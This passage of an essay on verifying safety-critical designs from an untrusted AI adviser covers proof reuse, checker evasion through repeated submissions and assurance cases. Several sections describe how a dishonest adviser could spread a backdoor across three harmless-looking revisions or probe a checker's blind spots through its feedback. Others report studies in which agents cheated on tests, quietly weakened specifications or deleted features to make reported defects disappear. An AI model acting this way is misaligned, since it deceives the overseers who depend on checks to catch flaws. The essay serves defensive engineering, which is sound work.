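Ding and Shang prove that keeping old results is safe if no result depends on itself, the graph records every dependency, and the tool follows two rules. It must recheck every affected item against its revised statement, and it must accept a result only after accepting everything that result depends on.

Recording every dependency is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose the proof for the valve's table assumes that only the table changes the stored count. A revision then adds a data logger with a bug that makes it write past the end of its own memory and overwrite the count. Neither the table nor its contract has changed, so a tool that tracks only which functions call each other would keep the old proof. The valve could then fail to open, even though the table's proof is still recorded as valid.

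Shared tools are dependencies too. A new compiler, a corrected processor model or a repaired proof checker (such as Lean's after the 2026 bug) can affect every result that relied on the old version.

The existing proof already covers some changes. If it holds for every stored pressure limit up to 12 bar, it also holds for every limit up to 10 bar, so engineers can narrow the permitted range without a new proof. Extending the range to 14 bar would require one.

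A saved result must also record exactly what the tool proved, including the assumptions. Lwin found that a Lean proof file could add a false assumption. Lean correctly accepted a theorem that depended on it, but VeriPy reported the theorem as if it held without the assumption. Lwin changed VeriPy to reject these files.

An adviser that supplied its own list of dependencies could leave one out on purpose. Engineers should therefore use their own tool to work out the dependencies from the design, and keep the saved results where the adviser cannot change them.

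### A backdoor in three harmless changes

A dishonest adviser could also spread a backdoor over several revisions of the valve program:

1. The program sets a flag in memory when the sensor sends a certain 24-bit pattern, supposedly to help technicians with calibration. Nothing reads the flag.
2. The program gains a "hold" flag that keeps the valve in its present position, for use with test equipment that will arrive later. Nothing sets this flag yet.
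3. The adviser rearranges the memory to save space, and both flags end up in the same place.

The pattern now sets the hold flag, and the valve stays shut. A reviewer who read only the changes would have seen a diagnostic, an unused test feature and some tidying. After the second revision, the proof of the opening rule still succeeded because the hold flag was always off. If the dependency graph does not include the memory layout, the tool will still treat that proof as valid after the third revision.

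A full check of the third version would find the backdoor, because the opening rule has to hold for the current program regardless of its history. Engineers can therefore reuse earlier results during development, then run a full check on the version they intend to build. In the model of checking time, this raises the total from 240 hours to 340, which is still far below 2,100. The final check should include the search for hidden functions, since a function that leaks data could be assembled in the same way without breaking any rule. Reviewers also need to read the final program as a whole, because flaws can accumulate over many rounds even when nobody plans them.

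### How much reuse saves

In October 2026, Ding and Shang measured the savings from reusing earlier results when checking programs that run AI models on graphics chips. Full checking repeated everything. Node reuse kept a proof in the dependency graph if its premises had not changed. Query reuse also kept the solver's answers to individual queries if the formula, checker, specification and solver settings were the same. This helps because a single proof may involve many queries.

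| Sequence of versions | Full checking | Node reuse | Query reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, after five steps of added detail | 0.96 s | 0.38 s (2.51 times as fast) | Not measured |
| Seven edits by an AI agent | 10.74 s | 10.56 s (1.02 times) | 8.56 s (1.25 times) |
| All 59 versions from the same project | 83.04 s | 81.66 s (1.02 times) | 72.17 s (1.15 times) |

The matrix program suited reuse because each step added detail to a design without changing the earlier steps. The agent's edits changed an existing program, and each one invalidated a large proof that contained most of the work, so r in the cost model was close to 100% for node reuse. Query reuse did better because many of the queries in that proof were unchanged.

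The matrix program also shows why r should measure work rather than the number of obligations. At the fifth step, the tool repeated only 27 of 92 solver questions (29%) but still took 40% as long as a full check. At the first step, it could reuse almost nothing, and record-keeping made the check slightly slower than a full one.

These checks took seconds, not counting the agent's work or compilation. The researchers also developed query reuse on this same series of edits, so it might save less on another project. The checker could not prove 14 of the 59 versions by any method.

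Lwin studied whether seeing the old proof helps an AI write a new one after code changes. An AI first made 12 changes to six small Python functions. In separate sessions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a model from the same family as that AI, had up to three attempts to prove that each new version met its specification and behaved like the old one. It could see the old proof in half of the trials and had to start from the specification in the other half.

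The model succeeded in 14 of 24 trials with the old proofs and 10 of 24 without them. The whole difference came from one function, which tidies the names of software packages. Its old proof happened to show how the checker's library handles text patterns, and the model had no other source for this. When Lwin gave that information to both groups, both succeeded in all four trials at the first attempt. The study therefore does not isolate a benefit from reusing proofs, and it may only show that an AI needs good documentation for its tools.

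Across the ten pairs of trials where both groups succeeded, the model needed slightly fewer attempts with the old proofs (12) than without them (16). Four of the 12 changes had no old proof material to give the model, and most of the failures came from limits of the tools, so an experiment with larger functions could turn out differently.

### Re-proving xv6

The xv6 proof is hard to reuse because it covers the compiled bytes. One new line of source code can move much of the kernel to new addresses, which breaks proofs even about functions whose source didn't change. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human proof engineers would be willing to repair everything after each recompile. They report that an agent made these repairs within several hours every time.

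They moved the proof to a new version of the kernel 26 times, and records survive for 25 of these updates. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts from a person. Times ranged from two minutes to 12.2 hours. The slowest update took so long because a new check in the source code had changed a specification, and most of the kernel had also moved. Together, the 25 updates took 157 prompts and 39.5 hours, or 1.8% of the agents' time on the project.

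Most of this work was mechanical. The updates changed about 1.5 million automatically generated lines and 118,000 lines of specifications and proofs. Agents also wrote scripts that reduced the work needed for later updates, for example by replacing fixed addresses with names.

Comparing the 35 minutes with the person-year that seL4's reply permissions took would be misleading, because most of the xv6 changes were bug fixes and other small corrections. Some also came before the proof was complete, when there was less to repair, and none added a feature that affected the whole kernel. The figures are good evidence that agents have made routine repairs quick, but weaker evidence about large redesigns.

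Changes to the hardware model took longer than a typical kernel update. One update corrected the bug that could restore a deleted memory mapping. It also made other changes to the model and required the researchers to revise the page-table proofs, which took 10.9 hours of agent time. Two smaller updates took 1.7 and 0.8 hours.

Changing existing specifications was the slowest part of Kaashoek and Zeldovich's project. Strengthening the specification of one system call could require edits in many files. When they began proving what the system prints after "echo hello world", they found that many of their specifications were too weak. They discovered the gaps one at a time, and each round of revising and trying again took about an hour. Agents were also worse at revising old specifications than at writing new ones, and sometimes returned to the original design.

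Reviewing the proof design before writing the proofs helped. After the researchers adopted a more realistic model of shared memory, one agent spent about two days redesigning the proofs for the disk cache without success. The researchers then had two other agents review the design, and the three agents passed it back and forth about ten times in a few hours. The first agent then finished the proofs in about two hours.

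Combining specification changes into one revision could also reduce re-checking time. Under the cost model, three changes that each affect the same 60% of the obligations take 186 hours to re-check if made separately and 62 hours if made together.

### Machine time and human attention

The hours in the cost model can be computing time or people's time, and AI affects the two differently. People now spend far less time repairing proofs. A typical xv6 update needed two prompts, whereas seL4's developers had spent days or months. Computing time has not fallen in the same way, because agents now do work that people used to do, and reuse saved as little as 2% on the real edits that Ding and Shang measured. But computing time is often short enough for this not to matter. Checking the whole xv6 development from scratch takes about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine, so it is easy to run a final check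 without any reuse.

Zheng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* that an AI may quietly weaken a specification during repeated repairs. Nobody has to reread the specification to check for this if its hash is unchanged. If the specification has changed, someone still has to read the change, judge whether it is right, and think about what else it affects.

Suppose 20 of the 100 hours in the first check are human reading and the other 80 are computing. If people reread everything after each of 20 revisions, they will spend another 400 hours, even if the computing takes no time. If they read only the 5% that changed, they will spend one hour per revision, or 20 hours. A complete reading of the final version adds 20 more, for a total of 60 hours of reading, including the 20 in the first check. A single specification change that affects 60% of the material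 would take 12 hours to read.

If an adviser produces a revision every ten minutes, people will soon fall behind, even if each revision takes only an hour to read. Engineers can let the proof tools reject most versions and read only those that pass.

Test results are harder to reuse than proofs, because a small change can alter the timing or performance of the whole system. Zheng and colleagues needed about four hours to measure one AI-written database design under different workloads, and their search for a better design ran for weeks. They propose having an AI discard weak candidates before the full measurements. Engineers could do the same with early versions of the burner controller, but the version they intend to install still needs the full set of tests on a real vessel.

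## How repeated submissions can weaken a check

A checker that misses 5% of flawed designs may be less reliable in practice than it seems, because an adviser rarely submits only one design. Each time engineers reject a design and ask for another, the checker could miss a flaw in the new one.

### The arithmetic of trying again

Let m be the checker's miss rate. Suppose every design the adviser submits is flawed, and the checker's mistakes on different designs are independent. The checker then rejects all of n designs with probability (1 − m)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one gets through is

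1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

With a miss rate of 5%, this is 5% for one try, 40% for ten, 64% for 20 and 92% for 50.

Most advisers will also submit sound designs. Let f be the share of submissions that are flawed, and s the probability that a sound design passes. On each try, the checker accepts a flawed design with probability f × m and a sound one with probability (1 − f) × s. Otherwise it rejects the design, and the adviser starts again with the same odds. The number of earlier rejections therefore makes no difference to the share of flawed designs among those accepted, which is

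f × m ÷ (f × m + (1 − f) × s)

If a tenth of submissions are flawed and sound designs pass 90% of the time, the share of accepted designs that are flawed is 0.005 ÷ (0.005 + 0.81), or 0.6%. If sound designs pass only 1% of the time, perhaps because a faulty test rig fails almost everything, the share is 0.005 ÷ (0.005 + 0.009), or 36%. It rises because the checker now rejects nearly all the sound designs, even though it catches flaws as well as before. Engineers could notice the problem from the number of tries needed to get a design accepted, which averages 1.2 in the first case and 71 in the second.

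Checks that reject good work may be common. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which tested AI agents on rebuilding old software, found 28 defects in its own checkers. Of these, 24 made the checkers reject correct work and two made them accept incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the AI model.

The share of flawed designs stays constant only if every request is equally difficult. Suppose half of a company's requests are easy and half are hard, and that 10% of submissions for easy requests are flawed, compared with 99% for hard ones. Sound designs pass 90% of the time in both groups. Among designs accepted on the first try, 6% are flawed. By the tenth try, almost all the easy requests have been settled, and 85% of the designs accepted then are flawed. Acceptance after nine rejections is therefore much weaker evidence that a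 design is sound than acceptance on the first try.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in short programming tasks. They had AI models write at least 200 programs for each task, accepted the first that passed the standard tests, and checked whether it was correct with a much larger set of tests. The more attempts a model needed, the more likely the accepted program was to be wrong. Weaker models' passing programs were also wrong more often. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found the same link between a model's accuracy and its false passes on three sets of tasks.

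Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing was free. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try. The models are now old, and for some of them errors rose only slowly with the number of attempts. But the harm from a burst vessel is far more than four times the value of a working controller.

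### How feedback reveals blind spots

The adviser can get a flaw through in fewer tries if it learns from its rejections. Suppose it knows 20 ways to hide a flaw in a design, and the checker misses exactly one of them. If the adviser picks a way at random each time, it needs 20 tries on average. If it remembers which ways have failed and doesn't repeat them, it needs 10.5 on average and never more than 20.

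Detailed reports make this much faster. If the checker lists every flaw it finds, the adviser can submit one design with all 20 and see which flaw is missing from the list. It can then submit a second design with only that flaw, which will pass. A miss rate that engineers measured on first submissions is therefore a poor guide to how often the checker will miss flaws once the adviser has read its reports.

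An adviser can also find a blind spot while just trying to pass. In one task that involved rebuilding old software, agents had to write a program that simulates fluid flow. The checker gave full marks to a 134-line program that contained no simulation. That program used exact solutions printed in the specification and always reported an important error measure as zero. The three strongest models had written real simulations, but nobody could tell this from their scores.

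Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, tested whether agents cheat more when they can resubmit their work after feedback. They changed the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. For example, it could edit the tests or write a program that counted how often it had been called and changed its answer. On tasks from real software projects, allowing up to ten submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% and the success rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%. The effect was modest because agents already cheated often without feedback. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and newer ones may behave differently.

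### What a reused test can still show

Statisticians have studied a similar problem. Developers usually test a trained model on a holdout set, which is data they kept out of training. If they keep adjusting the model after seeing its score, they gradually fit it to the holdout set too. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of Kaggle competitions, where competitors can submit many models and see how each scores on the same test set. When the organisers finally use a fresh set, the scores are often worse.

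In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), the same researchers demonstrated this with random data. They gave each record 10,000 random measurements and a label chosen by coin flip, so no model could predict the labels correctly more than 50% of the time. They then selected 500 measurements that seemed related to the label in both the training set and the holdout set, which had 10,000 records each. A model built from these measurements was over 63% accurate on the holdout set but did no better than chance on fresh data.

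Their theory limits the damage by counting the possible feedback. Suppose engineers test valve programs on 30,000 randomly chosen pressure emergencies, which they keep secret. A program that fails in one emergency in 1,000 will pass them all with probability

0.999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁴

This assumes that the adviser wrote the program without any feedback from the test. If the feedback so far contains k bits, the adviser could have received any of 2ᵏ messages and could write a different program in response to each. The chance that a program this bad passes is then at most 2ᵏ times as high.

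The bound depends heavily on what the engineers disclose. If they report only that a program failed, and stop at the first pass, the adviser gets the same message every time and could have written all its programs in advance. Allowing 20 tries therefore raises the bound only twentyfold, which is still negligible. But if the engineers also identify the first emergency that the program failed, each report has 30,000 possible values. After two reports, the bound for the next program is about 1 in 12,000. After three, it exceeds 1 and no longer guarantees anything. The test might still work, because a program that had only memorised three emergencies would probably fail others.

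Dwork and colleagues also designed Thresholdout, a method that lets a holdout set be reused more times. For the burner controller's neural network, the adviser could measure accuracy freely on the training data. The software would then compare that result with the accuracy on the holdout set. It would return the training result if the two were close. Otherwise, it would return the holdout result with random noise added and use up part of a fixed budget. Once the budget ran out, it would stop returning results. In the experiment with random labels, this method prevented the false 63% result.

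These methods preserve the strength of a test but cannot add to it. If random tests are unlikely to hit the valve's 24-bit trigger on the first submission, the engineers cannot improve those odds by keeping the tests secret.

### Security over many revisions

Repeated revision can also damage a design that was sound at the start. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) began with ten C and Java programs in which reviewers and analysis tools had found no vulnerabilities. They asked GPT-4o to revise each program ten times, with requests for more speed, new features, better security or unspecified improvements. Nobody corrected the code between rounds.

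The average number of vulnerabilities per program was 2.1 in the early rounds and 6.2 in the last three. Shukla and colleagues report that critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds. The original programs had no known vulnerabilities, so this increase must be relative to a later version. Requests for features produced 158 distinct vulnerabilities, and requests for security produced 38. In one case, the model made a memory function faster by removing the check that kept it within its allotted space.

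In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) tested whether a check after every round would prevent such losses. AI models revised each of 24 small Python and Java programs, up to 392 lines long, for ten rounds. In the main comparison, GPT-5-Nano made the revisions under different gates, which are checks that a revision must pass before it replaces the previous version. One gate used Semgrep, a static analyser, to reject any revision with new vulnerabilities.

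Static analysers look for known patterns, so they can miss the removal of a protection. To measure these losses, called latent degradation, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 review the first and last versions. The table gives the share of revision chains that ended with more problems than they started with.

| Gate | More serious Semgrep findings | More latent security defects | Total lines changed |
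|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% | 71,998 |
| Static analysis | 0% | 20.8% | 71,348 |
| Tests | 10.4% | 22.9% | 40,977 |
| Tests and static analysis | 0% | 12.5% | 39,590 |
| Full SCAFFOLD-CEGIS system | 0% | 2.1% | 58,216 |

The static-analysis gate stopped every increase in serious Semgrep findings, but latent degradation was more common with the gate than without it. In one example, the model was asked to simplify the code and deleted a function that validated users' input. Semgrep reported nothing new because another protection against the same attack remained. In another example, the model sped up a program by making it silently ignore errors.

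Chen and colleagues suggest that passing the scan encouraged the model to attempt larger changes, but the total number of changed lines was almost the same with and without the static-analysis gate. The increase in latent degradation may also be partly due to chance. If each gate was tested on 96 chains, the number used per model elsewhere in the paper, the increase is from 12 chains to 20, which is not statistically significant. The results are better evidence that a static-analysis gate fails to prevent latent degradation than that it causes more.

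The full system looks for security-critical code, such as functions that validate input or check users' permissions, and rejects any revision that removes it. It also runs the tests and the static analyser, limits how many lines a revision may change, and tells the model why earlier attempts failed. Latent degradation fell to 2.1% (two chains, if there were 96), a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

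The protected elements probably account for much of the reduction in latent degradation, because tests and static analysis together left the rate at 12.5%. But Chen and colleagues did not measure latent degradation with each part of the system removed, so the limit on changes and the feedback may have helped too. They confirmed the example cases by hand but otherwise relied on one AI judge. The system also left 23% of the requested revisions unfinished. GPT-5-Nano was a small model for its time, and stronger models might lose fewer protections.

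A larger study, *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026), found less damage. It examined 5,968 attempts by two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, to write configuration files for cloud services. A scanner reported security problems, and the models had up to five rounds to fix them. In 13.8% of attempts, a security check that had passed later failed. Many of these cases were ambiguous because one check can apply to several parts of a file. A stricter count gave 3.3%, but it can miss real failures that affect only one part of a file.

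More than a third of the failures under the broader count disappeared in a later round. The average share of checks passed rose from 73.2% to 83.1% after three rounds and then changed little, so Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping at three. But the same scanner supplied the feedback and the score, so the experiment could not measure protections that the scanner did not check for.

### Repairing a fault by deleting the feature

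When an agent learns that part of a program is faulty, removing that part may be the easiest way to satisfy the checker. If the fault is in how the valve's program compares the two sensors, an adviser might delete the comparison. That would remove the reported fault, but also the protection against a failed sensor.

*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) measured how often agents do this. Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 proposed changes to real software projects, each of which added a small feature. Three Claude models each worked on every change five times, for 125 runs per model. Wynter counted a run as a deletion if the defect was gone but the agent had removed or emptied a file the change had added, or had undone a change that only renamed something.

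The agents first worked alone, with instructions to review the change and fix any problems. In other runs, they received reports from a commercial checker called CodeAssure, with or without a warning about deleted files.

| Model | Deletions working alone | With reports, no deletion warning | With reports and deletion warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 of 125 | 19 of 125 | 7 of 125 |
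| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 of 125 | 29 of 125 | 2 of 125 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 of 125 | 17 of 125 | 0 of 125 |

Fable, the largest model, deleted features most often when working alone. It would have scored 80% if Wynter had counted only whether the defect was gone, but it repaired the defect and kept the feature in 45% of runs. With reports and the deletion warning, the repair rate rose to 93%, counting only repairs that also compiled.

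The warning covered only whole files, so it could miss behaviour removed from within a file. Across all the set-ups, Wynter found 21 repairs in Python projects where the agent kept the file but removed the behaviour that the change had added. For example, agents deleted a validator to satisfy a rule about which parts of the program could depend on each other.

An incomplete report could also mislead an agent. One change contained four broken calls to a function, but the checker reported only one. In four of its five runs with the deletion warning, Haiku fixed that call and stopped, and the checker then reported no remaining problems. Without the checker's reports, Haiku had repaired the defect every time.

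Asking for another round can do harm even when nothing is wrong. On five changes without defects, agents working alone made unnecessary edits in 64% to 100% of runs, and Fable deleted the feature in five of its 25 runs.

Wynter works for the company that develops CodeAssure, and CodeAssure was configured with the rules that the planted defects broke. The comparison between agents with and without CodeAssure's reports is therefore a less reliable guide to other projects. The counts of deletions by agents working alone do not depend on how good CodeAssure is.

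### Limiting what an adviser can learn

Engineers can divide their checks into an open set, which the adviser may use without limit, and a held-back set, which it never sees. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, partly because an agent can hardly pass a contradictory test that it cannot see. Success on the original tasks also fell, so the adviser still needs some open tests.

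Suppose an open check and a held-back check each miss 5% of flaws, independently of each other. A flawed design has a 0.25% chance of passing both on its first submission. After many rounds of feedback, the adviser may be able to pass the open check every time, which raises the chance of passing both to 5%. If the engineers allow three attempts at the held-back check, the chance that a flawed design gets through rises to 14%.

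The engineers should therefore allow only a small number of attempts at the held-back check and set that number in advance. With a miss rate of 5%, two attempts keep the total risk just below 10%. With a miss rate of 0.1%, about 100 attempts would stay below that level. Attempts by other advisers count toward the limit if those advisers can see the same reports. Repeated checks of an unchanged design also count, because an AI reviewer may reach a different verdict the second time. When the attempts run out, the engineers can reconsider the request, but relaxing the check or loosening a random restriction after a refusal would reward the adviser for failing.

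An adviser also needs an acceptable way to give up. Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for human help when they thought a task was impossible. This reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

The improvement in Wynter's repair rates suggests that withholding all feedback would waste much of an honest adviser's ability. The engineers can give detailed reports from the open checks and only a pass or fail from the held-back ones. Proof tools need less secrecy because a proof covers every reading. If a tool reports the 24-bit pattern that keeps the valve shut and the adviser changes the trigger to another pattern, the proof will fail again. For this reason, Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as free of false passes. This is true only if the specification is right and the checker has no exploitable bug,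 and thousands of attempts give an adviser more chances to find an error in either.

Engineers can also list the elements that no revision may remove. For the valve, these would include the second sensor, the comparison between the two sensors and the watchdog timer. A rule about behaviour, such as the sensor rule, is harder to evade than one that protects only a function's name, because an adviser can keep the name and delete the code inside the function. Large revisions deserve extra attention. In Agyekum and Santos's study, rounds in which a passing check later failed changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 in other rounds.

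Finally, the engineers need to run a fresh full check at intervals and on the final version, despite its cost. It should compare the design with the original requirements, not just the previous version. Shukla and colleagues recommend a human review after at most three rounds of AI revision. Their evidence comes from one old model, so three is a cautious starting point, not an established limit. Fresh random tests and reviewers who have not read the adviser's earlier explanations make the check more independent. If the design fails and the engineers tell the adviser why, they will need new tests for the next full check.

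## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to build the system

The engineers now have a proof, search results, test records and reviewers' comments, and somebody has to decide whether this evidence together justifies installing the valve. An assurance case sets out the reasoning behind that decision so that a regulator or a sceptical colleague can look for flaws in it.

### How an assurance case works

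The case starts from a claim about the system, which an argument divides into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Bloomfield and Rushby have developed a strict version called Assurance 2.0, in which the larger claim must follow logically from the smaller ones. A side-claim gives the reason they are enough, for instance that they cover every part between the pressure sensor and the valve.

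Evidence often supports a weaker conclusion than the one engineers want, so Bloomfield and Rushby separate what was measured from the useful conclusion. They also ask whether the evidence would fit the opposite conclusion. Suppose the valve program passes tests on 30,000 random sensor readings, and the engineers want to conclude that it has no trigger. A program with a 24-bit trigger would pass the same tests 99.8% of the time, so an engineer who put the chance of such a backdoor at 1% before the tests should still put it at about 1% afterwards. The proof is much stronger evidence, because the backdoored program would fail it.

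Anyone can record a doubt, called a defeater, against any claim, piece of evidence or step in the argument. The engineers must either refute it or accept it as a remaining risk. They keep the refuted ones on file so later reviewers can see whether someone has already answered their objection. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reason for each doubt, the assumptions behind it and how much it could weaken the argument. If an assumption later changes, the engineers know which doubts to reopen.

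One proposed measure of confidence is the number of doubts the engineers have resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that this measure does not define how much each resolved doubt should add to confidence. An adviser that drafted the case could score very well by listing 50 trivial doubts and refuting them all.

### A case for the relief valve

Suppose the engineers want to claim that no hidden function can hold the valve shut once the pressure has been above 12 bar for five readings. A short case might look like this:

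| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The readings show the true pressure | Two sensors from different makers, and a rule that opens the valve if they disagree | Both sensors could report the same false value | Accepted |
| The port rule expresses the claim | It rejected every planted backdoor, and a second engineer's version agreed with it | Both engineers may have missed the same danger | Accepted |
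| The program obeys the port rule for every input | A machine-checked proof about the compiled code | The compiler may have added a trigger | Refuted, because the proof covers the compiled code |
| The same program, checked again | Two different proof checkers accepted the proof | A forged proof could exploit a bug in each checker | Accepted |
| The controller runs that program | Engineers read its memory with a separate device and compared every byte | An intruder could change the program later | Refuted, because nobody can rewrite this type of memory |
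| The chip behaves like its model | Microscope images of sample chips match a layout the engineers checked | The installed chips may differ from the samples | Accepted |
| Nothing else can block the signal | The wiring diagram and an inspection | The valve's drive may contain its own chip | Refuted, because the drive is a plain magnet and spring |

The engineers can add up the remaining doubts without assuming that they are independent. If the larger claim is false, at least one of the smaller claims or the side-claim must be false, so the doubt about the larger claim is at most the sum of the doubts about those claims. Suppose they put the doubt at 1% for the readings, 2% for the rule, 0.2% for the program, 0.1% for the memory, 1% for the chip, 0.1% for the signal and 0.5% for the side-claim. The doubt about the larger claim is then at most 4.9%.

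These percentages are judgements, and another team might choose different ones, but they still help in deciding what to do next. Halving the doubt about the program would reduce the total only to 4.8%, while doing the same for the rule would reduce it to 3.9%. So another week on the hazard analysis would probably help more than a third proof checker.

A doubt of 4.9% is too high if a hidden function could burst the vessel by itself. The engineers can add a bursting disc, a thin metal plate that breaks at a set pressure and lets the steam out. They could choose one that breaks at 14 bar, between the highest pressure calculated earlier with a working valve, 13.1 bar, and the 15 bar the vessel can withstand. The disc contains no program and does not depend on the sensors. If it fails in one emergency in 1,000, independently of the controller, the chance that a hidden function exists and the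 disc also fails in a given emergency is at most about 1 in 20,000.

Someone must then accept the risk from any doubts that remain. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its AI models were not yet capable of scheming against their developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that, for safety-critical systems, reviewers check that developers have assessed, communicated and accepted the risk of every remaining doubt. The reviewers found that the DeepMind case left some doubts unaddressed, so they did not assess confidence in it. They also advise reviewers to identify the weakest parts of a case before reading the developer's list of them. For the valve, the adviser should not write the developer's list.

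Rejecting a design also carries risk. If the valve already in service sticks in one emergency in 50, rejecting a better one because of a small remaining doubt could lead to deaths. The engineers should compare the new design with what would otherwise protect the vessel.

### What the rules require of a design tool

Safety standards require more rigorous work when a failure would do more harm, and most treat a tool that writes code differently from one that only formats a report.

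| Industry | Main standards | Grades of harm | Rule for a tool that writes code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | DO-178C and DO-330 | Level A (worst) to E | Qualify the tool, unless somebody verifies its output |
| Industrial plant | IEC 61508 | Safety integrity level 4 (strictest) to 1 | Show that the tool does what its documentation says, or control the failures it could cause |
| Cars | ISO 26262 | Level D (worst) to A | Judge whether a tool error could go unnoticed, and qualify the tool if so |
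| Medical devices | IEC 62304 and ISO 13485 | Class C (worst) to A | Validate the tool for its intended use, in proportion to the risk |

In aviation, flight controls are at level A and in-flight entertainment is at level E, according to Aerospace Testing International. To qualify a tool under DO-330, the developer must show how it was specified, built and tested. The most demanding of the five qualification levels applies to a tool that writes level A software whose correctness nobody verifies afterwards. A large language model would be very hard to qualify at that level, because its behaviour comes from training, not from a list of requirements that someone could trace and test.

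Engineers can avoid the problem by verifying everything the model produces. A 2026 conference paper by EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, applies this principle to AI tools. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification. If engineers rely on the output without that check, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

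The same principle applies to AI reviewers. If a company drops a human review because an AI has already read the code, the AI has become a verification tool and may itself need qualification. Qt's *Axivion for AI Powered Workflows*, a page advertising a code analyser, describes one way to avoid this. Customers can use AI to write and repair code, but the analysis that approves it contains no AI.

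Under IEC 61508, the relief valve would get a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. At level 3, a safety function that acts only occasionally may fail on no more than about one demand in 1,000. That limit applies to random hardware failures. For software, the level determines how rigorous the development methods must be, because nobody can calculate a failure rate for design mistakes in the same way. The calculation therefore leaves out backdoors. The tool rules in these standards were also written to address honest mistakes, while separate security standards, such as IEC 62443 for industrial control systems, deal with attackers.

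### What regulators have said about AI-generated designs

Most of what regulators published on AI in 2025 and 2026 concerns AI that runs inside a product. The detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that EASA proposed in November 2025 cover systems that learn from data. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a later extension will cover generative AI. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 deals with medical devices that contain AI. A pacemaker program that an AI adviser wrote, but that contains no AI, would come under the ordinary rules for medical software.

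In *Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) forbids its staff to cite the output of generative AI as direct evidence for a decision.

Nuclear regulators have come closer to addressing AI-generated designs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not regulate AI as a separate technology and found its existing framework generally sufficient. But a review for the NRC identified 71 regulatory guides with possible gaps and recommended general guidance on subjects such as developing software with AI.

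Britain's nuclear regulator commissioned two reports from Adelard, a safety consultancy. One of them, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), identifies generative AI that both writes and tests software as a particular concern, and predicts that off-the-shelf products will contain more and more AI-written code. A nuclear operator could therefore install such code without having asked for it. The report also suggests that AI may be easier to justify at the design stage than during operation, because people have a better chance of verifying its output.

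Standards for AI design tools are still being developed. ISO/IEC TS 22440 will cover the use of AI to design, develop and verify safety functions, according to BSI, the British standards body. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) mentions a draft appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Thales' *Trustworthy AI Engineering* (2026), a position paper by the aerospace and defence company, calls such a framework crucial. Until the framework exists, each company has to agree with its regulator on how to apply rules that weren't written for language models.

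### Whether a regulator has approved such a design

There appears to be no public record of a regulator approving a safety-critical design that it knew came from an AI adviser. Unreported cases may well exist, since most embedded-software developers surveyed by RunSafe had already put AI-generated code into production.

One of the closest documented examples comes from JetZero, a US company developing an airliner whose wings and fuselage form a single shape, so a change to one affects the other. JDA Aviation Technology Solutions' *BWB and AI* (2026) reproduces an article about a demonstration in which AI agents varied the design, generated the new shapes and sent them to aerodynamic analysis programs overnight. An experienced engineer had supplied the design rules. The agents were exploring early concepts for the airliner and a military tanker, and engineers can do the detailed design later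 with traditional tools. A regulator reviewing the finished aircraft would judge its design and test results, and might never see the thousands of rejected versions.

Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that, in a US Department of Energy test, an AI tool turned existing safety documents into a 208-page chapter of a nuclear licence application in about a day, compared with four to six weeks for a team of people. An expert compared the result to a "Revision 0 document", or first version. The tool did not design the reactor. In a separate research project, NRC staff have been developing software that optimises the design of reactor cores.

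An older precedent is ACAS X, which advises pilots on how to avoid collisions. Its developers wrote a model of how aircraft move and a score for each outcome, and a computer used these to calculate the table of advice that the system uses in flight. An industry standard for the first version appeared in 2018, which shows that regulators can accept logic that no person wrote line by line. But the calculation followed a published method that engineers could examine and repeat, and they can't do this with a language model's reasoning.

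### Whether an adviser can earn lighter checks

If an adviser produces a thousand good designs, engineers will want to spend less time checking the next one. Brian Neff, an engineer at Liquid Instruments interviewed in Kalnoskas's *Trust but Verify*, supports this. He compares AI to a new engineer, who is supervised closely at first and less after showing good judgement. He tested his company's AI tool by asking for a data buffer he had already built. The tool asked questions he had not considered and found new ways to test the design. Neff's company sells the tool, and one success on a familiar problem is limited evidence, but most workplaces do treat new staff this way.

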